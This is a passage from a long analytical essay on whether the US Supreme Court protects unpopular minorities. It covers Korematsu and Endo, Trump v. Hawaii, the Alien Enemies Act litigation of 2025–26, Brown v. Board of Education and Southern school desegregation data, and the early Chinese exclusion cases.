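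### The dissents

Justice Owen Roberts argued in dissent that the majority had decided a hypothetical case. One military order forbade Korematsu to leave the area, and another forbade him to stay unless he was in an assembly center, which Roberts called "a euphemism for a prison". In his view, the army had designed the two orders as a trap, and the Court had upheld a citizen's punishment for refusing to go to a concentration camp.

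Justice Frank Murphy accepted that judges should give military commanders wide discretion, and asked only whether removing everyone of Japanese ancestry had some reasonable relation to the danger. He concluded that it did not after examining DeWitt's report on the removal. DeWitt had called Japanese Americans "an enemy race" and treated the absence of any sabotage as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming. Murphy thought a commander's opinions about race and culture deserved no special respect from a court, because they were not military judgements.

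Murphy also disputed the claim that there had been no time to hold hearings. Nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the army had removed the last person. Early in the war, 112 British tribunals examined about 74,000 German and Austrian foreigners in six months, interning only 2,000 and freeing about 64,000 from any special restrictions. By Murphy's count, DeWitt had 112,000 people to consider, many of them children or elderly. Nobody had accused any of them of espionage or sabotage after Pearl Harbor while they were still free.

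Justice Robert Jackson thought courts could never properly judge a claim of military necessity, because the evidence would be secret and the judges would have to take the general's word. He concluded that courts should refuse to enforce military orders based on such claims, rather than declare them constitutional. He argued that an unlawful order would end with the emergency, but a ruling that approved it would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official who could claim an urgent need.

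Jackson's approach would have avoided the precedent but done little for the people in the camps. He would have reversed Korematsu's conviction, but he did not think the courts should have interfered with the army's programme. He wrote that the main restraint on military commanders must be "the political judgments of their contemporaries". For Japanese Americans, those contemporaries included white farmers who wanted to be rid of competitors, and the attorneys general of California, Oregon and Washington, who had filed a brief supporting exclusion. Murphy quoted the head of one growers' association admitting to "selfish reasons".

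Roosevelt had appointed five of the six justices in the majority, and had promoted the sixth, Stone, to chief justice. That fits Dahl's account of how a coalition comes to control the Court. But Roosevelt had also appointed Murphy and Jackson, who dissented, so appointments cannot explain how the justices divided.

The same Court defended unpopular groups against state and local governments. In 1943 it protected Jehovah's Witnesses whose children refused to salute the flag. In April 1944 it struck down the rule that kept Black voters out of the Texas Democratic primary, a case Thurgood Marshall argued (discussed in a Washington Monthly review of a book on the wartime Court). Neither ruling required the justices to overrule the president and the army during a war.

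### Endo and the end of exclusion

On the same day as Korematsu, the Court ruled unanimously for Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whom the army had removed from Sacramento. In July 1942 she had asked a federal court to free her, and the judge took a year to refuse. Officials cleared her as loyal in August 1943, but she did not apply for the further permit she needed to leave camp. Before the justices, the government conceded that she was loyal and argued only that it needed to control where people like her settled, because many communities were hostile to them.

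In the Supreme Court's *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), Justice William Douglas rejected this argument without deciding whether Endo's detention violated the Constitution. He read the 1942 act and Roosevelt's orders as aimed only at espionage and sabotage. A loyal citizen posed no danger of either, so the civilian agency that ran the camps had no authority to hold her. Roberts agreed that she should go free but objected that Congress had funded the camps knowing how they worked. Douglas's approach let the Court avoid accusing the president or Congress of wrongdoing, and it left Congress free to authorise such detention in clearer words.

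The timing made the ruling safer still. On December 17, the day before the decision, the army announced that it would end the mass exclusion on January 2, 1945. The federal commission that later investigated the removals found that by the spring of 1944 the War Department saw no military need for exclusion, but Roosevelt did not agree to end it until after he won re-election that November. The Interior Department had also promised the justices in October that it would obey an order to release Endo.

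The army may have acted when it did because officials expected to lose. If so, the Court hastened the release of people still in the camps. The camps held about 80,000 people in July 1944, including nearly 19,000 in a separate camp for those whom officials considered disloyal and their children. But as Murphy pointed out, the decision did not let Endo go home, because the order excluding her from Sacramento was still in force. She could return because the army lifted that order.

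The fear of Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor was one of the temporary "ill humours" Hamilton described, and judges should have found it easier to resist than a majority's settled policy. But the Court gave no relief from detention until the government had already decided to end the exclusion.

### The later record

In the early 1980s, the legal historian Peter Irons and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found government files showing that officials had misled the Court. DeWitt's report suggested that Japanese Americans had been signalling to enemy ships, but the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Federal Communications Commission had both found no basis for this. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote warning the justices that these findings contradicted the report, but their superiors weakened it until the warning disappeared. The department had also failed to tell the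 Court that a naval intelligence officer had recommended judging people individually.

The War Department had altered DeWitt's report as well. In the first version, he wrote that nobody could reliably separate the loyal from the disloyal and that lack of time was not the reason. Officials had him change this because the government planned to argue that it had lacked time for hearings. Black's opinion relied partly on that argument, stating that "time was short".

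A federal judge in San Francisco vacated Korematsu's conviction in November 1983, and courts overturned Hirabayashi's convictions by 1987. In *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), a federal commission concluded that military necessity had not justified the removal. Congress apologised in the Civil Liberties Act of 1988 and gave $20,000 to each survivor. Elected politicians provided the most substantial remedy, but they did so more than 40 years after the removal, when it no longer carried much political risk.

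Korematsu needed two more votes, and he might have won them if the government's lawyers had been honest about the intelligence reports. But the majority chose to defer even though they could already read Murphy's dissent, which showed how weak DeWitt's reasons were.

### Trump v. Hawaii

The district judge who cleared Korematsu could not overrule the Supreme Court, so the precedent survived until the justices returned to it in Trump v. Hawaii (2018). Donald Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States when he was a candidate, and as president he restricted entry from several countries, most with Muslim majorities. The justices upheld the third version of this policy five to four.

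Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the ruling to Korematsu in her dissent. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that Korematsu was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had no place in constitutional law, but that it had nothing to do with the case before him. He reasoned that the wartime government had forced citizens into camps explicitly because of their race, whereas Trump's order did not mention religion and applied to foreigners seeking to enter the country, over whom the law gives presidents much more power.

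Sotomayor answered that the majority had condemned Korematsu while repeating its reasoning. In both cases, she argued, the government made a broad national security claim and withheld much of the information behind it, and the Court accepted the claim despite strong evidence of hostility to the group affected.

Roberts was right that the two policies differed greatly in what they did to people. Sotomayor's criticism of the method is also persuasive. The majority in 2018 asked only whether the policy had a plausible purpose apart from hostility to Muslims, which is an easier test for a government to pass than the one Black announced in 1944. Rejecting Korematsu makes it harder for a later government to defend mass detention by race, but it does not stop judges from deferring to a security claim when the government avoids naming the group it has in mind.

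### Rights cases in war and peace

Korematsu may be an extreme case, so it cannot show how courts usually behave in wartime. The Court seems to have been less deferential in Ex parte Milligan (1866), but it decided that case the year after the Civil War ended. It held that the military could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open, and declared that the Constitution applied "equally in war and in peace".

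*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) reported the first large statistical test. It covered all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Court decided on the merits from the 1941 term through the 2001 term. The Court decided 23 percent of them during the Second World War, the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the Gulf War or the war in Afghanistan. Only 62 cases arose from a war itself, such as those about the draft, war protests or relocation.

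The researchers matched each wartime case with peacetime cases that were as similar as possible in how liberal the Court was, how important the case was, how the lower court had ruled and when the Court decided it. Simply comparing how often people won in war and in peace would be unreliable, because the Court might have been more conservative, or the claims weaker, during some wars.

*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* reports that, in cases unrelated to the war, a person claiming a violation of rights was about ten percentage points less likely to win in wartime. Such claims succeeded about 49 percent of the time from the 1953 term on, so a drop of ten points is large. The effect extended to cases about race and sex discrimination. It was consistent during the Second World War but small during the Vietnam War.

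In cases that arose from a war, the researchers found no detectable difference between how people fared when the Court heard their cases during the fighting and how they fared when it heard them afterwards. They suggest that in these cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask instead whether Congress and the president followed the proper process. The two decisions of December 1944 fit this account well. Black stressed that Congress had backed the army's power to exclude, and Douglas freed Endo because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised her detention.

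The result for war cases is much weaker evidence than the result for ordinary ones. If the 62 cases had been split equally between wartime and peacetime, and people had won half of each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point effect. The study also compares only cases that arose from war. If the justices defer to the government on military matters both during and after a war, this method would find no effect of war. The study's own summary includes Korematsu among the restrictions that the Court would not have tolerated in peacetime, which is hard to reconcile with the view that war makes no difference in such cases.

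The effect on ordinary cases may pass quickly. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties after the September 11 attacks, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. In 2008 it ruled in Boumediene v. Bush that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in court. A temporary shift can still do lasting harm if later judges apply the wartime rulings as precedents, and the 2005 study recommends that they give such rulings less weight.

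### The Alien Enemies Act in 2025 and 2026

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war, or when a foreign government carries out an "invasion or predatory incursion". Roosevelt used it against German, Italian and Japanese nationals in the Second World War. On March 14, 2025, Trump invoked it against Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. The United States was not at war with Venezuela, but he claimed the gang was invading the country at the direction of the Venezuelan government.

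The next day, officials flew many of the accused men out of the country, and some went to a high-security prison in El Salvador. A federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, ordered a halt, but the government did not turn back the planes already in the air. CBS News reports that its programme *60 Minutes* found that many of the men sent to El Salvador had no criminal record. As with Japanese Americans, the government had decided who was dangerous without first holding hearings.

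On April 7, in J.G.G., the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders by five votes to four. The majority held that detainees had to bring their claims in the districts where the government held them, which often meant Texas. But all nine justices agreed that the detainees were entitled to judicial review, and the Court required the government to give them enough notice to seek it.

Less than two weeks later, the government prepared to remove another group from northern Texas. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes* (2025) describes officials loading detainees onto buses bound for an airport. At 12:52 a.m. on April 19, the justices ordered the government not to remove any of them, with only Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissenting. In May the Court extended the block and said about a day's notice, with no information on how to object, was not enough.

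Steve Vladeck, a law professor who often criticises the Court's handling of emergency cases, said in August 2026 that there was no public sign that the government had removed anyone under the act since March 15, 2025, and he gives the Court much of the credit. The justices had acted within hours, while the president still wanted to carry out the policy. In 1944, by contrast, the Court freed Endo more than two years after she asked to be released.

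The justices also confronted less political authority than they would have by ruling against the government in Korematsu. Trump relied on a disputed reading of an old law, whereas Roosevelt had the support of an act that Congress had passed for the purpose. The Court expressly allowed the government to deport the same people under ordinary immigration law. That law normally gives people a chance to contest their removal, which is a real protection, but the ruling also let the administration achieve part of its aim without defying the Court.

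The Court never decided whether Trump had used the act lawfully. It sent that question to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. A three-judge panel ruled against him in September 2025 because it found no invasion or predatory incursion. The full court agreed to rehear the case at the government's request, which set aside the panel's ruling, and the government then deported all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. In August 2026, the full court dismissed the appeal, *W.M.M. v. Trump*, because it could no longer help any of them. Judge James Ho wrote separately that judges must defer to a president who declares an invasion.

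Vladeck thinks the government's tactics suggest that it expected to lose in the Supreme Court. But because the government avoided a final ruling, no binding precedent prevents this president or a later one from using the same theory. The dispute over the first flights is also unresolved. In July 2026, according to Mealey's, the full federal appeals court in Washington agreed to reconsider a panel's order ending Boasberg's criminal contempt proceedings.

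## Brown v. Board of Education: a national court against regional majorities

On May 17, 1954, the Supreme Court held unanimously in Brown v. Board of Education that states could not separate public school pupils by race. The federal government's lawyers had asked the Court in 1952 to rule for the racial minority, eight years after asking it to uphold the exclusion of Japanese Americans. The justices were reviewing state acts, so the majorities they opposed governed states, not the nation.

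### The states and the federal government

*Southern Schools*, by Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues, reports that the eleven states of the old Confederacy, six other states and the District of Columbia required segregated schools. The six, usually called the border states, were Delaware, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri, Oklahoma and West Virginia. All the states relied on Plessy v. Ferguson (1896), in which the Court upheld a Louisiana law requiring separate railway cars for Black and white passengers. Lawyers took the case to mean that "separate but equal" facilities were constitutional.

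The lawsuits decided in Brown came from South Carolina, Virginia, Delaware and Kansas. Kansas authorised segregation but did not require it, and its officials were slow to defend it. In November 1952, the Supreme Court noted in a short order, *Brown v. Board of Education* (1952), that Kansas had filed no brief, and asked for the state's views.

The Court had been moving away from Plessy for years. In 1938 it ruled against Missouri, which had refused to admit a Black applicant to its law school but offered to pay his tuition in another state. In 1950 it ordered the University of Texas to admit a Black law student. The legal scholar Andrew Kull argues in the *Journal of Supreme Court History* (1999) that a majority of justices had stopped believing in Plessy by 1938. In his view, they hesitated mainly because they did not know how much change they could order without provoking successful resistance.

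The federal government helped settle that doubt. The United States (1952) filed a brief on December 3, in the last weeks of President Harry Truman's administration. It offered the justices a cautious way to rule for the Black children without reconsidering Plessy. They could rely on lower courts' findings that the Black schools were physically worse in three of the states, and on the Kansas court's finding that segregation itself held back Black pupils' development. If the justices did reconsider Plessy, the government wanted them to overrule it, then let local federal courts arrange an orderly transition.

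The brief also argued that segregation was damaging American foreign policy. It quoted the secretary of state, who warned that hostility among normally friendly peoples was "growing in alarming proportions" and that Soviet spokesmen regularly exploited the issue. Restaurants in Washington sometimes turned away dark-skinned foreign officials, then served them after learning they were not Americans.

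National opinion narrowly favoured the ruling. Braver and Elinson report that in a Gallup poll taken the week after it, 55 percent of Americans approved and 40 percent disapproved. But civil rights mattered more to Southerners. Two years later, 40 percent of them thought it the country's most important issue, compared with fewer than 6 percent of people elsewhere. And 72 percent of Americans opposed withholding federal money from schools that refused to desegregate, a measure that later did much to end the South's resistance.

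### Bolling v. Sharpe

On the same day, the Court struck down school segregation in the District of Columbia in Bolling v. Sharpe. Congress, not a state, governs the District, so the justices relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process instead of the Fourteenth Amendment. They found it unthinkable that the Constitution would forbid the states to segregate schools but allow the federal government to.

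Bolling came closer than the other cases in this litigation to setting the Court against Congress, but it caused little conflict. The executive branch had asked the Court to rule this way, Washington's schools began desegregating that September, and Congress never restored segregation there. Dahl mentioned the case in a note but did not add it to his list of rulings against federal laws. Bolling shows that judges could protect a minority from a federal policy that had few committed defenders at the national level.

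### A shared norm without a lawmaking majority

Braver and Elinson explain why Congress did not act before the Court, although the president's lawyers and most of the public opposed segregation. The Democratic Party, which had dominated national elections since the 1930s, contained both segregation's strongest supporters and many of its firmest opponents, so its leaders tried to keep race off the agenda. The House sometimes passed bills against lynching or the poll tax, but Southern senators killed or weakened them through committee chairmanships and the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote by prolonging debate. Both presidential candidates in 1952 were weaker on civil rights than their parties' candidates had been in 1948.

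Dahl thought the Court could sometimes make policy, though "at very great risk", when a governing coalition was too divided on an issue to pass a law but many of its leaders still shared a norm. If the judges acted on that norm, their opponents would not have the votes to punish them. He thought this probably explained the Court's success in expanding Black voting rights and in Brown.

The reaction in Congress fits his account. In March 1956 nearly every Southern member signed the Southern Manifesto, which condemned Brown and promised to seek its reversal by lawful means. The 101 signers made up just under a fifth of Congress. With the Senate's rules and a few allies, Southerners could block civil rights laws, but the same obstacles to legislation now protected Brown, because Southerners had far too few votes to pass a law curbing the Court or an amendment overturning the decision.

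Dahl's explanation is easy to apply in hindsight, because one can always infer a shared norm from the Court's survival. In this case, the government's brief and the polls provide independent evidence of the norm. But the theory explains only why the Court survived. When Dahl called the Court's work on schools "relatively successful" in 1957, almost no Southern school district had admitted a Black pupil to a white school.

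Braver and Elinson think Dahl's followers underestimate how far judges can move ahead of politicians, and they point to the social position of lawyers. Among college graduates, 73 percent approved of Brown, compared with 45 percent of people who had not finished high school. The justices and their clerks belonged to an elite that had become liberal on race. After the second round of argument, only Justice Stanley Reed, a Kentuckian who avoided integrated social events, still clearly wanted to uphold Plessy. Even he had voted for Black plaintiffs in earlier cases about primaries, housing and graduate schools, and he joined the others in a unanimous decision.

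This point usefully adds to Dahl's argument but does not refute it. It helps explain why judges acted before Congress did, but Presidents Roosevelt and Truman had appointed eight of the nine justices, and their administrations drew on the same professional class.

### Bell and Dudziak on the interests served

Two law professors have given less flattering reasons for the national support. Derrick Bell, who had litigated school cases for the civil rights movement, argued in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980) that Black Americans win racial remedies only when doing so also serves the interests of powerful white people. He saw three such interests in 1954. Ending legal segregation would help the United States compete with Communist countries for the loyalty of newly independent nations. It would reassure Black veterans, who had fought for freedom abroad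 and come home to segregation. And it would remove an obstacle to industrial growth in the South.

Mary Dudziak developed the first of these in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), using diplomatic records that showed how closely American embassies followed foreign reporting on race. The publicity for Brown is consistent with her account. The government's Voice of America radio service immediately broadcast the decision around the world in 34 languages, while Universal Newsreels, which supplied news films to American cinemas, never mentioned it. When President Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to enforce a desegregation order in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, he told the public that the country's enemies were gloating.

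The Cold War cannot explain all of these rulings, because the Missouri law school case dates from 1938 and the Texas primary case from 1944, before it began. Nor did the justices mention foreign relations in Brown. Dudziak's evidence is much stronger for the executive branch, where officials gave this reason in their own documents, than for the judges. The Cold War also helps explain why Washington welcomed the ruling and then did so little about it, since a broadcast could improve the country's reputation in India or Ghana before any Southern school had changed.

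Bell's broader theory is harder to test, because one can find some white interest behind almost any reform if one tries hard enough. It does make one useful prediction, that support should fade when protecting the minority begins to burden the majority. Ending segregation laws placed no burden on white families in Ohio in 1954. Twenty years later, when judges were ordering buses to carry children between neighbourhoods in Northern cities, national support for desegregation orders was much weaker.

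### A decade of resistance

The Court did not say in 1954 how or when schools had to change. A year later, in a second decision known as Brown II, it left the details to local federal judges and told them to proceed "with all deliberate speed". In practice, Black families had to sue each school district separately.

In 1954 effectively no Black pupils in the eleven Southern states attended school with white children. In the 1963–64 school year 1.2 percent did, according to the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg in the Supreme Court Historical Society's journal. No Southern state had reached 6 percent. *From Brown to Busing* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2007), which uses records from most school districts in nine of the eleven states, reports that in 1960 only 3.2 percent of districts had any Black pupils in school with whites. Even in those districts, more than 98 percent of Black pupils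 attended all-Black schools.

State governments had worked to produce this result. By 1957 Southern states had adopted at least 136 laws and constitutional amendments to preserve segregation. Georgia threatened the pensions of police officers who failed to enforce its segregation laws, and Mississippi made it illegal to attend a desegregated school. Virginia closed public schools and gave parents money for private ones. The Louisiana legislature passed 92 measures in six sessions over a little more than a year. Voters rewarded this defiance, re-electing Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas by a landslide in 1958 after he opposed the court orders in Little Rock.

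Federal judges in the South could have overruled the legislatures, and some tried. But a judge could act only if somebody sued, and plaintiffs risked their jobs, their homes and sometimes their lives. By 1961 nobody had filed a school desegregation suit in Mississippi. By 1964 the country's main civil rights organisation, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), had helped bring only 30 school cases. Judges who sympathised with the states could also drag out a case. In Dallas, a suit begun in 1955 was still pending in 1960, though a higher court had reversed the trial court six times.

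Cascio and colleagues model a school board as weighing what it would gain and lose by desegregating. Before 1964 the main benefit was avoiding a lawsuit. Since only 7 percent of Southern districts were under a court order even ten years after Brown, most boards could expect few consequences for keeping segregation. Even a court order did not necessarily bring much change. In Little Rock, after federal troops and the Supreme Court had intervened directly, 69 of the 7,700 pupils at the supposedly desegregated secondary schools were Black in June 1963.

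Presidents mostly gave the courts little support. Eisenhower never endorsed Brown, and the NAACP's Roy Wilkins said that if Eisenhower had fought the Second World War as he fought for civil rights, "we would all be speaking German today". The Court had also lacked presidential support after Worcester v. Georgia (1832), when Georgia ignored its ruling and the president did not enforce it.

### The border states

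Schools in the border states desegregated much sooner. By the 1956–57 school year, 70 percent of districts there had begun to end legal segregation, as Braver and Elinson report, and 30 percent of Black pupils attended school with whites. By 1963–64, before Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act, more than half did.

No border state had begun desegregating its schools before Brown. These states might have desegregated anyway, because Black people made up about 10 percent of their population, compared with 25 percent in the South, and segregation was less entrenched. But Justice Reed, who knew the region, expected segregation there to last another 15 or 20 years without a ruling.

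Braver and Elinson test whether local politicians would have acted on their own by looking at parks and golf courses, where integration should have been easier than in schools because nobody has to attend and people mix less. Louisville, Kentucky, had already integrated its hospitals and buses, but it fought lawsuits over its parks for years and gave way only after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated recreation in 1955. Baltimore opened its golf courses to Black players in 1934 and again in 1942, but white complaints made it reverse the decision within a month each time. It integrated them for good in 1951, after a federal judge had let it choose between integration and separate days for each race, and the separate days had lost the city money and annoyed white golfers.

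The comparison is persuasive for those two cities, but they are a small sample. Braver and Elinson concede that Missouri was probably moving towards integration before Brown, and they found little evidence about Oklahoma or West Virginia. Still, between a few years and two decades of integrated schooling is a large benefit for the children concerned.

The number of those children was limited. According to census figures in Cascio and colleagues, about 14 percent of the Black school-age children in the two regions lived in the border states and 86 percent in the South. In 1964 about 57 percent of Black pupils in the border states attended school with whites, and about 2 percent of those in the South did. For both regions together:

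(0.14 × 57%) + (0.86 × 2%) ≈ 10%

Ten years after Brown, roughly one Black pupil in ten attended school with white children in the places that had required segregation. The Court could get officials to comply if they disliked the ruling but would not fight it. Most Black children, however, lived under governments that were determined to resist, and the Court could not make those governments comply.

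### What moved the South after 1964

In the 1972–73 school year, more than 91 percent of Black pupils in the South attended school with whites, and at least 80 percent did in every Southern state. Federal policy changed in four ways between the two dates.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the attorney general to sue school districts, so Black families no longer had to bear the risk and expense of suing. It also banned racial discrimination in any programme that received federal money, and allowed officials to cut off funds to programmes that discriminated.

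This threat mattered little until 1965, when the Elementary and Secondary Education Act greatly increased federal spending on schools. Its largest programme, Title I, paid districts according to how many poor children they had, which favoured the South. The median Southern district could increase its budget by about 20 percent by complying with the Civil Rights Act.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare then had to decide what counted as compliance. In its first guidelines, in 1965, it asked for little more than a plan and the transfer of a handful of Black pupils. In 1966 it expected districts that had transferred 4 or 5 percent of their Black pupils to triple that share. By 1968 it wanted plans to eliminate separate Black and white schools by the autumn of 1969. It also carried out its threats, and by late 1966 it had delayed or ended payments to more than a fifth of Southern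 districts.

The courts eventually became stricter. Most districts had adopted "freedom of choice" plans, which let pupils apply to any school. Few Black families dared to apply to white schools, officials rejected many who did, and no white pupils moved to Black schools. In Green v. New Kent County (1968), the Supreme Court held that such plans were not enough and that districts had to produce integrated schools promptly. In October 1969, it rejected the Nixon administration's request for more time in Mississippi and ordered districts there to desegregate at once. In Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg (1971), it approved busing pupils to balance schools by race.

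The next table combines figures from *From Brown to Busing* and a second study, *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009). Their samples differ slightly, and both studies weight every district equally, regardless of size.

| Autumn | Southern districts with any Black pupils in school with whites | Black pupils in school with whites, average district |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2% | under 0.1% |
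| 1964 | 26% | about 1% |
| 1966 | 99% | 18% |
| 1968 | nearly 100% | 41% |
| 1970 | nearly 100% | 95% |

A Black pupil counts as being in school with whites even if the school has only one white pupil, so these figures overstate how much children mixed. A stricter measure is the share of pupils who would have to change schools for every school to match its district's racial mix. In the average Southern district, this share fell from 72 percent in 1968 to 25 percent in 1970, before Swann allowed busing on a large scale.

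### Separating the money from the court orders

The timing suggests that politicians started desegregation and judges finished it. Almost three-quarters of Southern school districts desegregated for the first time between 1964 and 1966, while the number under court order rose much less. After 1968, the courts took the lead. President Richard Nixon stopped withholding federal money when he took office in 1969, but segregation fell most between 1968 and 1970, as the Supreme Court grew stricter.

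Timing alone cannot separate the causes, since the Civil Rights Act, the new money and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 arrived within about a year of one another. Cascio and colleagues found a way to isolate the money. Each district's grant depended on two numbers:

grant = number of poor children × half the state's average spending per pupil

Two equally poor districts could therefore have different amounts of grant money at stake because one was in a state that spent more on schools. If the money affected how districts behaved, the gap in behaviour between poor and rich districts should have varied with state spending as the gap in their grants did.

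Each additional $100 in grants per pupil, in 2007 dollars, lowered the chance that a district had less than 2 percent of its Black pupils in school with whites by 8.4 percentage points. The average grant of $277 lowered it by about 23 points. The researchers calculate that the grants account for about 36 percent of the move away from such token desegregation between 1964 and 1966. As a check, they looked for the same pattern in 1964, before the grants existed, and did not find it.

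These districts did only what the government required. The grants moved many of them from below 2 percent to between 2 and 6 percent, but had no detectable effect on higher levels of integration. The average district would have needed about $1,200 per pupil to move beyond token desegregation, or 72 percent of its usual spending per pupil. The size of that sum shows how strongly white school boards wanted segregation and how weak a court ruling was on its own.

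The grants also reduced the courts' workload. Each $100 lowered the chance that a district was under court order by 6.6 percentage points in 1966 and by about 10 in 1970. The researchers estimate that without the grants, courts would have had to supervise three times as many new districts to achieve the same result by 1966.

The method compares districts that had more money at stake with districts that had less, so it cannot measure anything that affected them all equally, such as the threat of a suit by the attorney general. The cause of the remaining 64 percent of the early change is therefore unclear. The method also cannot be used after 1966, because Congress changed the formula.

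For the later period, the best evidence of the courts' effect comes from districts with large Black populations. These districts resisted desegregation hardest and were the most likely to end up under court order. Yet by 1970 they were not much more segregated than others, which Cascio and colleagues take as a sign that the orders worked. Just under half of Southern districts had not come under court supervision by 1976, but many of these were avoiding a lawsuit they expected to lose.

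Judges and officials also relied on one another. The federal appeals court for the Deep South drew on the department's guidelines when it tightened its requirements in 1966, and the Supreme Court borrowed language from the guidelines in *Green*. When the Nixon administration neglected the law, lower courts forced it to resume enforcement in the cities, according to Frankenberg and colleagues.

### Did Brown lead to the Civil Rights Act?

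Rosenberg concludes from this history that courts acting alone can produce almost no social change. He compares 1.2 percent after ten years of a constitutional right with 91 percent after eight years of federal pressure. His conclusion is hard to dispute for the eleven Southern states in the first decade. But he gives too little credit to the border states, and his comparison leaves out the work of the courts after 1968, when half of the change took place.

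The harder dispute is over indirect effects. If Brown made the Civil Rights Act possible, the Court deserves part of the credit for everything the Act achieved. Rosenberg found very little evidence that it did. Magazines gave civil rights no more attention in 1958 and 1959 than in several years of the 1940s. Senators spoke some four million words on the 1964 bill but mentioned Brown on only a few dozen of the thousands of pages of debate. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson did not cite the Court as a reason to act. Kennedy's first bill, in February 1963, was modest, and his administration supported a strong one only after the protests and violence of that spring.

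Silence in a debate is weak evidence, however, because a senator trying to win over doubtful colleagues had good reason to talk about policemen attacking children instead of a decision that half the country thought had caused more trouble than it was worth. Counting speeches would also miss a legal connection between Brown and the 1964 Act, which banned discrimination in schools that took federal money. Under Plessy, a state could have argued that separate schools were not discrimination. Congress could have answered that argument in the Act, but supporters would then have had to win a vote on school segregation itself, which they had never done before 1954.

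The legal historian Michael Klarman agrees with Rosenberg that violence against protesters led to the Act, but he traces the violence to Brown. Before 1954, he argues, many leading Southern politicians were moderate segregationists who tolerated gradual reform in matters such as voting and public transport. Brown raised the most inflammatory issue, Black boys and white girls in the same classroom, and voters turned to extremists. One was Eugene "Bull" Connor, who controlled the police in Birmingham, Alabama. In 1963 he used dogs and fire hoses on peaceful demonstrators, many of them children, in front of television cameras. Northern viewers were appalled, and Congress responded with the Act. Klarman calls this chain of causes "strikingly indirect, and indeed almost perverse".

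Rosenberg's evidence supports two links in that chain. Faubus's victory in 1958 shows voters rewarding defiance, and Kennedy changed his mind after events in Birmingham. The link between Brown and the violence is the weakest. White Southerners had attacked Black people who demanded their rights long before 1954, so a mass protest movement might have met a brutal response even without Brown. Gregory Elinson and the political scientist Ruth Bloch Rubin have also argued that Southern leaders in Congress organised much of the resistance from above, rather than following angry voters. If they are right, Brown still triggered the backlash, but the backlash looks less inevitable.

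Braver and Elinson accept Klarman's account and think the Court deserves credit for the result. They point out that Martin Luther King Jr. staged protests where the police were likely to react violently, to show Northerners that segregation rested on violence. In their view, the movement first needed some part of the national government to take its side, and only the Court would.

Brown probably sped up the Act, though nobody can say by how many years. But many victims of the backlash, unlike King's followers, had not chosen to risk violence. In Mississippi, there were 35 shootings, 65 bombings and six murders in the summer of 1964 alone. This route to protection also depended on a larger public outside the region that had the power to intervene and could be shamed into using it. Without such a public, a ruling like Brown might provoke attacks that nobody would step in to stop.

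### Brown and the five questions

At the state level, Brown clearly passes the first two tests of a protective ruling, because white majorities in the South wanted segregation intensely and held power before the decision and for years after it. The case is therefore strong evidence that a national court will defy regional majorities. It is almost no evidence that such a court will defy a national majority, since no national majority was prepared to defend segregation and the executive branch opposed it.

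The answer to the third question, whether the Court blocked the policy, depends on the time and place. The Court struck down the segregation laws in 1954, but in 1955 it let school boards delay compliance indefinitely. Boards in the border states mostly obeyed the ruling within a few years, while those in the South continued to segregate until 1964 or later.

Brown meets the fourth test, that the block lasted, because no later Court has allowed a state to segregate its schools by law. Wider efforts to integrate schools lasted less well. In Milliken v. Bradley (1974), the Court ruled 5–4 that judges could not normally include suburbs in a city's desegregation plan, with all four of Nixon's appointees in the majority. Frankenberg and colleagues describe a ruling that year as the first since Brown to limit desegregation policy. In 1991 the Court allowed judges to end desegregation plans where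 districts had done what was feasible, and many integrated schools in the South became segregated again.

Brown changed children's lives within a few years in Washington and much of the border region. In Mississippi, a Black child who started school in 1954 would normally have finished in 1966, almost certainly without ever sharing a classroom with a white child.

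## Rulings that did protect an unpopular minority

In Brown v. Board of Education, the Supreme Court overrode state governments. Judges have a harder time protecting a disliked group from Congress or the president. Most of the best examples concern immigrants or prisoners. The main exception is the Jehovah's Witnesses, whom the Court protected from local schools.

### Chinese immigrants, 1889 to 1922

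Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country in 1882. Both parties supported the ban, and Chinese immigrants could not become citizens, so they could not vote against the politicians responsible. At first, federal judges helped them. Labourers already living in the United States could leave and return if they held a certificate, and judges in San Francisco heard thousands of petitions from passengers whom officials had refused to let ashore and released most of the petitioners.

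In October 1888 Congress cancelled the certificates that allowed Chinese laborers to return to the United States, stranding some 20,000 people abroad. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years, was at sea with a valid certificate when the law passed. Officials turned him away a week later. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in Chae Chan Ping v. United States (1889). Justice Stephen Field wrote that if Congress considered "foreigners of a different race" dangerous, its decision was "conclusive upon the judiciary".

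Congress next acted against Chinese people inside the country. A law of 1892 gave labourers a year to obtain a certificate of residence. A judge could deport any labourer found without one unless the labourer had a good excuse and "at least one credible white witness" to his residence. One of the three men in Fong Yue Ting v. United States (1893) had applied in time, but an official rejected his witnesses because they were Chinese. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three. Justice Horace Gray reasoned that deportation is not a punishment for crime, so a person facing it has no right to a jury trial. Field dissented this time, because these men were lawful residents.

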